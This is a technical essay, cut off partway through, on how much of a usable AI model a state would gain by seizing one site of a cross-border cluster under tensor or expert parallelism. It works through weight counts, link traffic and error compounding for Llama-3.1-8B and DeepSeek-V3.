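# How much of a working AI model one site holds under tensor parallelism and under expert parallelism

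## Tensor parallelism, expert parallelism and a cluster split between countries

Tensor parallelism and expert parallelism are two ways to divide an AI model among many chips when it is too large for one. Engineers normally use them within one building, but in principle a developer could use them across buildings in different countries. Suppose a company trains or runs a model across two sites, one at home and one abroad, and the foreign government seizes the site in its territory. The government now has that site's chips and some of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model can do. The remaining weights are in the other country, and the link between the sites no longer works. How much of a working model does the government have?

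How much of a working model one site holds depends on how the developer split the model. Here, a site is one data centre, or a group of them, under a single country's physical control, and a fragment is the part of the weights held there. Physical control is different from ownership or legal reach. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues used a dataset of 775 data-centre projects outside the United States to estimate how often the operator's nationality could bring a data centre under a foreign state's law. In a seizure, the operator's nationality matters little compared with who can physically enter the site.

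### Why a model might straddle a border

Developers use several sites mainly because of electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the largest training runs of the time well above 100 megawatts and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which is hard to obtain in one place. It names GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models that OpenAI and Google trained across more than one data centre, though the companies have not published the distances between the sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run on the spare capacity of 23 existing gas plants, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, and concludes that it is technically feasible. Developers do not have to split a run, though, because single sites have also kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power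 capacity at one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Some of the new sites are abroad because land and power are available sooner there. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In their model, a one-year delay cost the American data centre about $550 million of its roughly $10 billion life-cycle value, which is more than it would lose if the electricity price doubled. They estimate that getting from project approval to running chips takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates (before any delay from the war in Iran), 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Microsoft already advertises a network for connecting such sites. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes Scott Guthrie, a Microsoft executive, saying that the company can "combine multiple Azure AI data centers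 around the world" for large training jobs.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists as risks the theft of weights, the host state's legal powers over the operator, political leverage over a facility that cannot be moved, and physical attack. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. The law firm Quinn Emanuel also warns investors that a host state may change the rules after they have invested. Opinion in Washington is divided on how to respond. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended further data-centre partnerships with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with security measures attached. Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build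 data centres abroad. Trump gave competition with China as the reason and offered no details.

Most training over long distances, however, uses data parallelism, in which each site has a full copy of the model, trains it on its own share of the data and periodically synchronises with the other copies. A state that seized one of those sites would have the whole model. Pipeline parallelism divides the model by giving each site a consecutive run of layers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates it for developers whose individual sites are too small for a full copy. Tensor parallelism over long distances is further from practice. Kryś and colleagues describe methods that cut the traffic between full copies by a factor of up to about 500, but they leave open whether anything similar will work for tensor parallelism.

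One possible reason to accept the extra traffic is to make seizing the data centres less rewarding. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note that its author calls work in progress, proposes an AI project owned jointly by a group of democracies. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Each founding member would keep part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of the members would have to consent to decryption. The arrangement is meant to restrain the United States, which might otherwise take over the data centres once the project had succeeded. The note does not specify how to divide the weights, although the division would determine what each member actually had if the encryption failed.

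### Inside a layer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write, it picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats.

For each token the model carries a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, from the bottom of the network to the top. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It begins as an entry in a lookup table. It then passes through dozens of layers, and each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into the probabilities for the next token. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does two things to the residual stream $r$:

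$$r \leftarrow r + \text{attention}(r), \qquad r \leftarrow r + \text{feedforward}(r)$$

Attention moves information between tokens. A layer has many attention heads, often several dozen. Each head compares the current token with the earlier ones, assigns each a weight and outputs a weighted average of the information from them. The heads work independently. An output matrix then converts their results into vectors the same size as the layer's input and sums them.

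The feed-forward part processes one token at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple non-linear function to get its activation. It then multiplies its own fixed output vector by that activation. The feed-forward output is the sum of all these vectors. The attention and feed-forward outputs are therefore both sums of parts that can be computed independently before they are added, and tensor parallelism relies on this.

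A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part, in most or all layers, with many separate feed-forward networks called experts. A small network, the router, scores the experts for each token and selects the $k$ with the highest scores, a procedure known as top-k selection. Only those experts run. Many models also have one or more shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router does; the ones that depend on the router are routed experts. For an input $x$ the output is

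$$y = S(x) + \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $S$ is the shared expert, $E_i$ is routed expert $i$ and $g_i$ is a weight that comes from the router's score. The point of the design is economy: the model can have a great many weights while each token passes through only a few of them. The router in each layer chooses afresh, so one token visits different experts on its way up. "Expert" is a slightly misleading word, since nobody assigns the experts their subjects and whatever division of labour there is comes out of training.

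### Two ways to cut it

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across devices. *Parallel Track Transformers* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the common form, which goes back to Nvidia's Megatron-LM. Engineers divide each weight matrix by columns or rows, each device computes with its own piece, and the devices then add up their results over the network.

If a feed-forward part has four neurons, site A might hold neurons 1 and 2 and site B neurons 3 and 4. Both sites have the same residual stream. For some token, the four neurons contribute 3, −1, 2 and −5 to the first number in the output. Site A's contributions add up to 2 and site B's to −3. These are partial sums, the share of a layer's output that one site can compute alone. The sites exchange them and add them to get the correct value, −1. Attention works the same way, with heads in place of neurons. Every layer needs two exchanges,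 one after attention and one after the feed-forward part, and neither site can correctly begin the next step until it has the other's numbers. The largest standard model that Wang and colleagues trained has 48 layers with 64 heads each. Split evenly between two sites, it would have 32 heads per layer at each site and need 96 exchanges per pass through the model. Under this layout, each site holds a slice of the model, meaning some of the heads and some of the feed-forward neurons in every layer.

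Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole and places different experts at different sites. Suppose each layer has eight routed experts and one shared expert, and the router selects two routed experts per token. Site A has experts 1 to 4, site B has experts 5 to 8, and both have a copy of everything else, including the attention heads, the router and the shared expert. If a token arrives at site A and the router selects experts 2 and 7, site A runs expert 2 and sends the token's vector to site B. Site B runs expert 7 and returns the output, and site A combines the two outputs. If the router had selected experts 1 and 3, site A could have finished the layer alone. Each site's fragment is an expert subset, which consists of some whole routed experts from every mixture-of-experts layer, usually with a full copy of everything except the routed experts.

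Developers often combine the two methods inside a data centre. The question of seizure is clearer if we treat them separately and assume that only one crosses the border.

Two further assumptions apply throughout. The first is that the site holds part of every layer, either some of its heads and neurons or some of its experts. The second is that the weights are readable, so the state that now holds the site can copy them out unencrypted, knows which part of the network each number belongs to, and took over before anyone wiped the machines. This second assumption favors the state. With encryption of the kind Forethought proposes, or a kill switch that worked in time, the state would have the chips but no usable model, whichever layout had been used.

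### What counts as useful

A fragment of a model can be useless as a product but still valuable to someone with chips and data, so a single measure of usefulness is not enough.

The simplest test is whether the fragment runs as it stands. Getting it to execute is a small programming job: an engineer deletes the missing heads and neurons from the code, or blocks the missing experts so that the router has to choose among those present. Whether the output is language is another matter, and the usual measure for that is perplexity. Researchers give the model a text it has not seen and record the probability $p_i$ that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over $N$ tokens,

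$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, equivalent to guessing at random among eight options each time. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 has a perplexity of 100,000, and a damaged model can do even worse by giving nearly all the probability to wrong tokens. Perplexities are comparable only between models that divide text into the same tokens and are tested on the same text.

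Perplexity is a poor measure of which abilities survive, since a fragment might produce smooth English and be unable to add. Researchers test abilities with benchmarks, and three are common in the experiments on damaged models. MMLU consists of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law and medicine. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems at primary-school level that take several steps to solve. The model has to produce the number itself, so guessing scores almost nothing. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. It has no agreed score for guessing, but the floor is probably above zero, because meaningless text can meet some of these instructions by chance. The best current models score close to the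 maximum on MMLU and GSM8K, so these tests are poor at ranking new models, but they still detect damage well.

Guessing matters because it flatters broken models. The same 48-layer model of Wang and colleagues scores 63% on MMLU. Imagine a fragment of it that scores 35%. Dividing one by the other suggests that 56% of the ability is left. But 25 points of each score are available to anyone with a die, and what remains above them is 10 points out of 38, or 26%. The retained score is this corrected ratio:

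$$\text{retained score} = \frac{s_{\text{fragment}} - s_{\text{guess}}}{s_{\text{full}} - s_{\text{guess}}}$$

Where the score from guessing is unknown, as with IFEval, the ratio goes uncorrected and probably errs in the fragment's favour.

Then there is the value of the fragment as a starting point. A state that has seized a data centre can try to repair what it has by training it further, and the proper comparison is with training from scratch, that is, training a model of the same shape from random starting weights until it is equally good. Rahman uses the standard estimate of training compute, $C = 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters (another word for weights) and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. For a mixture-of-experts model, $N$ counts only the parameters that a token passes through. Two models of the same shape have the same $N$, so the saving comes down to a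 ratio of tokens:

$$\text{saving} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{fragment}}}{D_{\text{scratch}}}$$

If a new model needs 10 trillion tokens to reach some score and the repaired fragment reaches it after 2 trillion, the fragment has saved 80% of the training. The saving may be much smaller for a good model than for a mediocre one, so a figure for it means little without the target score.

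## What one of two sites holds, counted for two models

The contents of a fragment can be calculated if the developer has published the model's dimensions. Many leading developers keep them secret, so the two examples here are open models from 2024. The example for tensor parallelism is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary transformer with 8 billion weights. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions. The example for expert parallelism is DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes it. Newer models outperform both, but the counting works the same way.

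### The algebra of a slice

A feed-forward part outputs $f(XA)B$, where $X$ is the vector from the residual stream, $A$ is the matrix with one column of input weights per neuron, $f$ is the non-linear function, and $B$ is the matrix with one output vector per row.

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, considered two ways to cut $A$. Cutting it by rows gives each site half of every neuron's weighted sum. Because $f$ is non-linear, $f(X_1A_1 + X_2A_2)$ does not equal $f(X_1A_1) + f(X_2A_2)$, so the sites would have to exchange numbers before they could even apply $f$. Cutting $A$ by columns keeps every neuron whole. If the engineers then cut $B$ by rows to match, so that site $i$ holds $A_i$ and $B_i$,

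$$f(XA)B = \sum_i f(XA_i)\,B_i$$

Each term is one site's partial sum, and the sites need only one exchange, at the end. The equation is exact. In Llama and DeepSeek models, each neuron has two columns of input weights and multiplies the two results, so it consists of three vectors. All three go to the same site, and the equation still holds.

For attention, if $H_h(X)$ is the result of head $h$, and $O_h$ is the block of the output matrix that belongs to it,

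$$\text{attention}(X) = \sum_h H_h(X)\,O_h$$

and each site adds up the heads it has.

Both equations leave $X$ undivided, so each site reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. Removing the other site's terms leaves a transformer of the usual form, with every layer and a full-width residual stream, but half as many heads and neurons in each layer. *TPHC* (2026) proposes a change to the layout but still starts from the same division.

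### Heads, norms and vocabulary tables

An attention head matches a query from the current token against a key from each earlier token, then averages vectors called values. To save memory, Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, each of which serves four query heads. A query head needs its keys, so engineers move a key-value head and its four query heads as a group. More generally, Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues (2025) state in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* that any device can compute a head as long as it holds all of that head's weights. The eight groups divide evenly among two, four or eight sites. With more than eight sites, the developer would have to copy key-value heads.

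Each layer also has two norms, which rescale the residual stream before attention and before the feed-forward part. Each norm has one weight for each number in the stream. Megatron-LM copies these weights to every device, so every site has all of them. In Llama-3.1-8B they total about 266,000, a negligible amount.

The vocabulary tables, which convert tokens to vectors and back, are a bigger problem for whoever holds the slice. Shoeybi and colleagues divided theirs by vocabulary, so each device had the entries for some of the tokens. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) also divides the tables in its formula for memory use. If the vocabulary is split this way between two sites, each site lacks the entries for half the tokens and can't read or write them.

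It matters which half of the vocabulary table a site holds. Tokenisers like Llama's number the single bytes first and then add longer pieces, roughly from common to rare. The site with the first half can therefore still spell out any text, though in shorter pieces than the model normally uses. The site with the second half could not represent many ordinary words. Meta made its vocabulary by adding 28,000 tokens for languages other than English to an existing set of 100,000, and if those come last in the table, the second site has all of them. A developer could also copy the full tables to both sites. They make up 13% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B but only about 0.3% in DeepSeek-V3.

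### An arbitrary half

The order of the neurons in a layer doesn't matter, because their contributions are summed. An engineer can shuffle the columns of $A$ and the rows of $B$ in the same way and get the same model. The same is true of groups of heads. De Reynal (2026), in *Affinity-Aware Sharding for Delayed Tensor Parallelism*, found that reordering changed the model's output scores by at most 0.0001, which is rounding error.

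The standard cut gives the first half of the neurons to one site and the second half to the other. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, so neither half is more important by design. De Reynal found that models retrained for delayed tensor parallelism, in which each device receives the others' partial sums late, did no better from the standard cut than from random ones, and writes that "contiguous is not a privileged layout." A slice is therefore close to a random sample of heads and neurons, so experiments that remove heads and neurons at random reasonably approximate the seizure of one site.

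The developer can exploit this freedom. Before dividing the model, it could test which neurons and heads contribute most and sort them so that the most useful ones stay at the home site. The whole model would work as before. Llama-3.1-8B offers 70 ways to pick four of the eight head groups in each layer, and vastly more ways to pick the neurons. The host state would then hold a slice less useful than a randomly chosen one, and could not tell this from the published dimensions.

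Whole experts can also be swapped, as long as their entries in the router move with them. In DeepSeek-V3, the grouping of the experts is also part of how the model works, because its developers spread each layer's 256 routed experts over eight servers during training and limited each token to experts on at most four of those servers. A developer could swap experts within a group or move whole groups without affecting the model, but moving single experts between groups would alter some of the router's choices.

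### Llama-3.1-8B in two halves

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has 14,336 neurons. The weights of one layer are:

$$\underbrace{2 \times 4{,}096 \times 4{,}096}_{\text{queries and output}} + \underbrace{2 \times 4{,}096 \times 1{,}024}_{\text{keys and values}} + \underbrace{3 \times 4{,}096 \times 14{,}336}_{\text{neurons}} \approx 218 \text{ million}$$

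The 32 layers come to 6.98 billion, and the two vocabulary tables add 1.05 billion, for a total of 8.03 billion.

One of two sites gets 16 query heads, 4 key-value heads and 7,168 neurons in every layer. These contain 3.49 billion weights, and half of each vocabulary table brings the total to 4.0 billion. If the developer copied the full tables to each site, the site has 4.5 billion weights, or 57% of the model. Neurons account for about four fifths of the weights in each layer, so most of the weights the site lacks are feed-forward weights, but it also lacks half of the attention heads in every layer.

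### DeepSeek-V3 in two halves

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and a residual stream of 7,168 numbers. The first three layers have ordinary feed-forward parts. Each of the other 58 has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, of which the router picks eight per token. Each expert has 2,048 neurons and therefore $3 \times 7{,}168 \times 2{,}048 \approx 44$ million weights. The routed experts together have

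$$58 \times 256 \times 44.04 \text{ million} \approx 654 \text{ billion}$$

of the model's 671 billion weights. The remaining 17 billion are everything else. Attention takes about 11.4 billion of them, the shared experts 2.6 billion and the vocabulary tables 1.9 billion. The feed-forward parts of the first three layers, with the routers, make up the rest.

Under expert parallelism between two sites, each site holds half of the routed experts and a copy of those 17 billion weights, for a total of $327 + 17 = 344$ billion weights, or 51% of the model. Each site has all 128 attention heads in all 61 layers and both complete vocabulary tables. It also has all of the first three layers, so it computes them exactly as the full model would.

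A tensor-parallel slice of the same model would have about 336 billion weights, within about 2% of the size of the expert-parallel fragment. The slice would have half of every component, including 64 heads in every layer and 1,024 of the 2,048 neurons in every expert, whereas the expert-parallel fragment has all of some components and none of others.

Under expert parallelism, a site's share of the total weights also understates its share of the weights used to process a token. Only 37 billion weights are used for any one token, and about 20 billion of them are in the eight routed experts. Every site holds the other 17 billion, whichever experts the router selects. Even if the developer spread the experts over eight sites, each site would hold 15% of all the weights but nearly half of those used for any given token.

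| Sites | Llama-3.1-8B slice: query heads, key-value heads and neurons per layer | Slice with vocabulary tables divided | Slice with vocabulary tables copied | DeepSeek-V3 subset: routed experts per layer | Expert subset with everything else copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16, 4 and 7,168 | 4.0 billion (50%) | 4.5 billion (57%) | 128 | 344 billion (51%) |
| 4 | 8, 2 and 3,584 | 2.0 billion (25%) | 2.8 billion (35%) | 64 | 181 billion (27%) |
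| 8 | 4, 1 and 1,792 | 1.0 billion (12.5%) | 1.9 billion (24%) | 32 | 99 billion (15%) |

These figures count only the weights that the site's chips work with, and its disks may hold more. During training, developers save checkpoints, snapshots from which they can resume after a failure. Meta's system saved the model state of every chip to shared storage. A developer that divides a model between countries therefore has to divide the checkpoints too. If it keeps complete checkpoints at both sites for convenience, a state that seizes either site gets the whole model, possibly a few hours out of date.

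### Layouts that separate attention from the experts

The figure of 51% with all attention intact assumes that attention and experts share the same machines. DeepSeek's own service works roughly like that. Its smallest unit for generating text has 320 chips, which hold 80 copies of the attention weights, each spread over four chips. Any reasonable division of those machines would leave dozens of complete copies at each site. The shared expert could be missing from one site, however, because DeepSeek put it on a set of 64 chips, together with spare copies of busy routed experts, and all 64 could be at the other site.

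*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two arrangements that Huawei's cloud service offers for mixture-of-experts models. In the first, attention and experts share chips. In the second, some chips run only attention and others run only experts, so the expert chips hold no attention weights and the operator can add capacity to each part separately.

If a border ran between those two groups of chips, the site with the experts would hold up to 654 billion of DeepSeek-V3's weights, or 97%. It could not relate any token to any other, because the attention weights would be at the other site, and it would probably lack the vocabulary tables too. The other site would hold at most 17 billion weights in all. A site's share of the weights is therefore a poor guide to what it holds unless one also knows which parts of the model those weights belong to.

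### Traffic between the sites

The same dimensions can be used to estimate the traffic between the two sites, which bears on how likely a developer would be to run either layout across a border. DeepSeek-V3 is the example for both layouts, although its developers did not use tensor parallelism in training and called it "costly".

Under tensor parallelism, each site sends its partial sum to the other twice per layer. A partial sum has 7,168 numbers, usually of two bytes each, so the data per token in each direction is

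$$61 \times 2 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.7 \text{ MB}$$

Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. The model needs 122 exchanges to generate a token, and each has to finish before the next computation can start. If the sites are 1,000 kilometres apart, this adds 0.61 seconds of waiting per token to the computing time.

Expert parallelism needs a round trip in each of the 58 expert layers. Those 116 one-way trips take 0.58 seconds, nearly the same delay. DeepSeek sends the vectors out at one byte per number and returns the results at two. If the far site adds up its experts' outputs before returning them, each token requires about 1.2 MB of traffic in total, or 0.6 MB in each direction when both sites start with equal numbers of tokens. This assumes that every token uses experts at the far site in every layer, which is nearly right.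 If the router picked four of the eight groups of experts at random, all four would be at the token's own site only once in 70 cases.

Training roughly doubles the traffic, because information also flows backwards through the network to adjust the weights. *The Life of a Token* (2026) counts two exchanges per layer in the forward direction and two in the backward direction for tensor parallelism. DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in just under two months. To do the same across two sites with tensor parallelism, the link would have to carry

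$$\frac{14.8 \times 10^{12} \times 2 \times 1.75 \times 10^{6} \times 8 \text{ bits}}{60 \times 86{,}400 \text{ seconds}} \approx 80 \text{ terabits per second}$$

in each direction.

| DeepSeek-V3 across two sites 1,000 km apart | Tensor parallelism | Expert parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| One-way trips per generated token | 122 | 116 |
| Waiting time per generated token | 0.61 s | 0.58 s |
| Data per token in each direction, forward only | 1.7 MB | 0.6 MB |
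| Link needed in each direction for training in 60 days | 80 Tb/s | 28 Tb/s |

A large developer could probably buy the bandwidth. One pair of modern long-distance fibres carries tens of terabits per second, so 80 terabits per second would take several pairs, running near capacity for two months. Compression would reduce the traffic. Dong, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Low-bit Communication for Tensor Parallel LLM Inference*, cut the partial sums from 16 bits per number to 4.2 on average, and the three models they tested kept between 97% and 99.5% of their accuracy. The same compression would cut 80 terabits per second to 21. But they tested only models that were already trained, and the rounding may do more harm during training.

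The delay is harder to deal with, because spending more money doesn't shorten it. At 0.61 seconds per token, an answer of 500 tokens takes about five minutes. Each token would take almost seven seconds between Virginia and Abu Dhabi, which are at least 11,000 kilometres apart. Singapore is only about 30 kilometres from data centres in the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor, so the delay between them would be under 20 milliseconds per token, which a user would hardly notice. Distance therefore rules out splitting a fast chatbot between continents, but not between countries as close as Singapore and Malaysia.

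The delay does less harm in training, because the chips can work on one batch of text while they wait for the numbers of another. In an example from *The Life of a Token*, eight chips take 3 milliseconds to run one layer forwards. Two exchanges over 1,000 kilometres would add 10 milliseconds, so the chips would be idle about three quarters of the time unless the engineers kept several batches in progress at once.

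These exchanges are slow even inside a building. De Reynal cites a measurement in which removing them sped up Llama-3.1-8B by 43% on eight chips in one server. DeepSeek found that with expert parallelism between servers, communication took about as much time as computing, before its engineers made the two overlap. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within small groups of closely linked chips. According to *Tensor-Parallelism with Partially Synchronized Activations* (2025), even the largest models typically use groups of eight. Arfeen and colleagues expect larger groups as hardware makers link more chips directly. One of Nvidia's newer systems links 72, but those chips are next to one another.

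### Would a developer do this across a border?

A developer that only wants more electricity or land has easier options than splitting each copy of a model between two sites. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on up to 16,384 chips. In the main phase, these were divided into 128 groups of 128, and each group ran the whole model. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips were enough for two full sets of experts. An engineer who had to move half of such a cluster abroad would move whole groups, so that the exchanges inside each group stayed within one site. The foreign site would then have a complete model.

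If a full copy does not fit at one site, the next option is to split the model between layers. DeepSeek-V3 would then send one vector per token between the sites in the forward pass and one in the backward pass, where tensor parallelism would send 122 partial sums in each. *GeoTrain* (2026), an automatic planner for training across several locations, assigns layers to sites in this way. In simulations with three sites and delays of up to 10 milliseconds, it chose plans with a single crossing between two of the sites and left the third unused. *TensorHub* (2026) covers another common case, in which a second data centre generates practice answers for reinforcement learning. It sends the model's weights to that data centre, which therefore also holds more than a fragment of the model.

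No developer appears to have published an account of tensor parallelism or ordinary expert parallelism between distant data centres. Google has said that it trained Gemini 2.5 across connected data centres, but that does not show how the model was divided among them. Even data parallelism, which exchanges numbers far less often, is sensitive to distance if the copies synchronise at every step. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) reports from simulations that distances of tens to hundreds of kilometres can noticeably reduce chip utilisation.

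Researchers are nonetheless trying to run expert parallelism across data centres. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *HybridEP* that it is almost entirely confined to high-performance clusters and can take more than 90% of training time on a slow network. They still expect it to spread across data centres as the number of experts grows. In experiments with up to four servers standing in for data centres, joined by 10-gigabit Ethernet, their system ran up to 5.6 times as fast as existing ones.

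HybridEP reduces traffic by sending compressed experts to the tokens, whereas ordinary expert parallelism sends the tokens to the experts. In the experiments, each server received the experts of all the others. A state that seized a site running this way during training could therefore find approximate copies of experts assigned to other sites, which weakens any protection that dividing the experts might give the model.

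*FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the design closest to a real expert subset. Each data centre holds some of the routed experts and full copies of the attention, norms, shared experts and vocabulary tables. During training, tokens use only the experts at their own site, so no vectors cross the link, and the sites periodically synchronise the weights they have in common. FoMoE reduced traffic by a factor of up to 1.42 compared with efficient methods that synchronise full copies, without worsening perplexity. The evidence comes from small models on controlled network links, and the figures for models of around 100 billion weights are projections. The savings should be greater for a model like DeepSeek-V3, because so many of its weights are in experts. If each routed expert were held at only one site, the sites would synchronise only the 17 billion copied weights, about a fortieth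 of the model.

That makes an expert subset abroad much more plausible than a slice. A developer might adopt something like FoMoE purely to save bandwidth and memory, whereas splitting a model by tensor parallelism over a long distance has little advantage except that each country holds less of the model. How well FoMoE would protect the model depends on how the experts are placed. With fixed placement, a site keeps the same experts throughout and never receives the others. With random placement, the experts move between sites at intervals. If each of two sites held a random half and the developer reshuffled them three times, a site that kept old copies would end up with about 94% of the experts, though many of its copies would be out of date. In the tests by Sani and colleagues, where every site trained on the same mix of data, the drawbacks of moving the experts outweighed any benefit,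 so a developer training that way would have reason to choose fixed placement.

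## How the error from missing parts arises and spreads

A transformer layer adds up many contributions, and both kinds of fragment lose some of them. A slice lacks half the terms of every sum, in attention as well as in the feed-forward part. An expert subset lacks terms only in the sum over routed experts, and its router can choose other experts to replace the missing ones. Simple geometry gives a first estimate of the error in each case, but the estimate depends on how similar the neurons or experts are to one another, which can only be determined by measuring trained models.

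### Half of a sum

Let $u = a + b$ be the correct update to the residual stream, where $a$ is the partial sum that the site can compute and $b$ is the one it lacks. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are independent, with an average of zero and equal variance. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two such vectors are almost exactly at right angles and have almost the same length. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular:

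$$\cos(a, u) = \frac{a \cdot (a+b)}{|a|\,|a+b|} \approx \frac{|a|^2}{|a| \cdot \sqrt{2}\,|a|} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so half of the sum is much closer in direction to the whole than a random vector would be. But the error $b$ is as long as the part that remains, and its squared length is half that of the correct update. If the developer had split the model between four sites, the cosine between one site's part and the whole would be 0.5, and with eight sites it would be 0.35.

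Doubling the partial sum to make up for the missing half increases the error. The error becomes $u - 2a = b - a$, whose squared length is $|a|^2 + |b|^2$, the same as that of $u$, so by this measure doubling the partial sum is no better than adding nothing.

The weak point of the calculation is independence. Several neurons may respond to the same feature of the text and push the residual stream in the same direction. If $\rho$ is the cosine between $a$ and $b$, and they are still equally long, then

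$$\cos(a,u) = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

| Cosine between the two halves, $\rho$ | Cosine of one half with the full update | Squared error, left as it is | Squared error, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.79 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 29% | 14% |

Doubling therefore helps only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. $\rho$ can be negative when the two halves partly cancel. In the earlier four-neuron example, site A's partial sum was 2 and the correct total was −1, so site A alone would have moved that number in the wrong direction.

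Direct measurements of $\rho$ in ordinary trained models are hard to find. *TPHC* provides some indirect evidence. It gives the model several parallel residual streams and lets each slice's output reach them separately. A model with 1.1 billion weights had a validation loss 0.7% to 1.0% lower with this design than with one that added the outputs first. Keeping the outputs separate should have helped little if they had been near copies of one another. However, the slices in that model also read different inputs throughout training, which may have made them differ more than the halves of a normal layer do.

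### From one layer to the next

The same loss recurs in every attention block and every feed-forward block, which makes 64 times in Llama-3.1-8B. Let $r$ be the correct residual stream before some block, $\hat r$ the fragment's version of it, and $e = r - \hat r$ the error so far. After the block, the error is

$$e' = e + b(r) + \big[a(r) - a(\hat r)\big]$$

The first term is the error carried up from the layers below. The second is the partial sum that the other site would have supplied. The third is the error in the output of the site's own heads and neurons, caused by an incorrect residual stream. If the site has the full vocabulary tables, the first attention block receives a correct input, but the feed-forward part just above it does not.

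Without the third term, the errors would not compound. The fragment's residual stream would consist of the token's original vector plus half of every update, and its cosine similarity with the correct stream would stay near 0.71 at any depth. The normalization layers would correct for the stream being too short, but not for its wrong direction.

A crude assumption shows how much the third term could add. Suppose that the output of a set of heads or neurons is exactly as wrong as its input, so that an input with cosine $q$ to the correct one gives an output with cosine $q$ to the correct one. If the updates are equally long and unrelated, and the token's original vector is small beside their sum, the cosine before update $n+1$ is

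$$q_{n+1} = \frac{0.71}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} q_j, \qquad q_1 = 1$$

After 64 updates it has fallen to about 0.23. This is an illustration rather than a forecast. A trained network may damp some errors, and attention may amplify others because it turns small differences in scores into large differences in weight.

Measurements show that small errors in every sum add up. *Echo* (2026) cites results from Dong and colleagues for Google's Gemma 2 27B, in which rounding the exchanged numbers to 4 bits lowered the score on ARC-Challenge from 62.4% to 57.5%. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, nearly all with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Measured above that level, the model kept about 87% of its score. For numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, good 4-bit rounding has a squared error of only about 1%, whereas the squared error of a slice starts at 50%. The extreme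 values in real models raise the rounding error.

The clearest evidence of compounding comes from mixture-of-experts models. In *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) scrambled the router's scores in OLMoE, a small open model with 16 layers that picks eight of 64 experts for each token. They tested two versions, each made by merging several specialised models, and scrambled each version in two random ways. The unscrambled models answered 50.8% of the ARC questions correctly. Scrambling one layer did no consistent harm, with scores between 49% and 53%. Scrambling four layers lowered the score to between 36% and 38%, and scrambling all 16 lowered it to between 18% and 25%, no better than guessing.

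Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, also found that single layers of OLMoE tolerate missing experts very well. They removed seven of a token's eight active experts at one layer and measured the change in log perplexity. At the five early and middle layers they tested, the average increase was below 0.083, a rise in perplexity of less than 9%. At the last layer it was 0.431, or 54%. Tests on one layer at a time can therefore make a model look far more robust than it would be if every layer lost parts at once.

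### How many picks survive

In an expert subset, the error begins only in the sum $\sum g_i E_i$ over the routed experts. Li and colleagues describe the standard way to run a model with missing experts. Just before the router selects experts, the software sets the score of every missing expert to minus infinity. The router then selects the eight experts with the highest remaining scores, so the next-best experts replace any missing ones that would have been selected.

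If a site has a random 128 of DeepSeek-V3's 256 routed experts in each layer, an average of four of the original eight picks are present. The probability that all eight are is

$$\frac{\binom{128}{8}}{\binom{256}{8}} \approx 0.35\%$$

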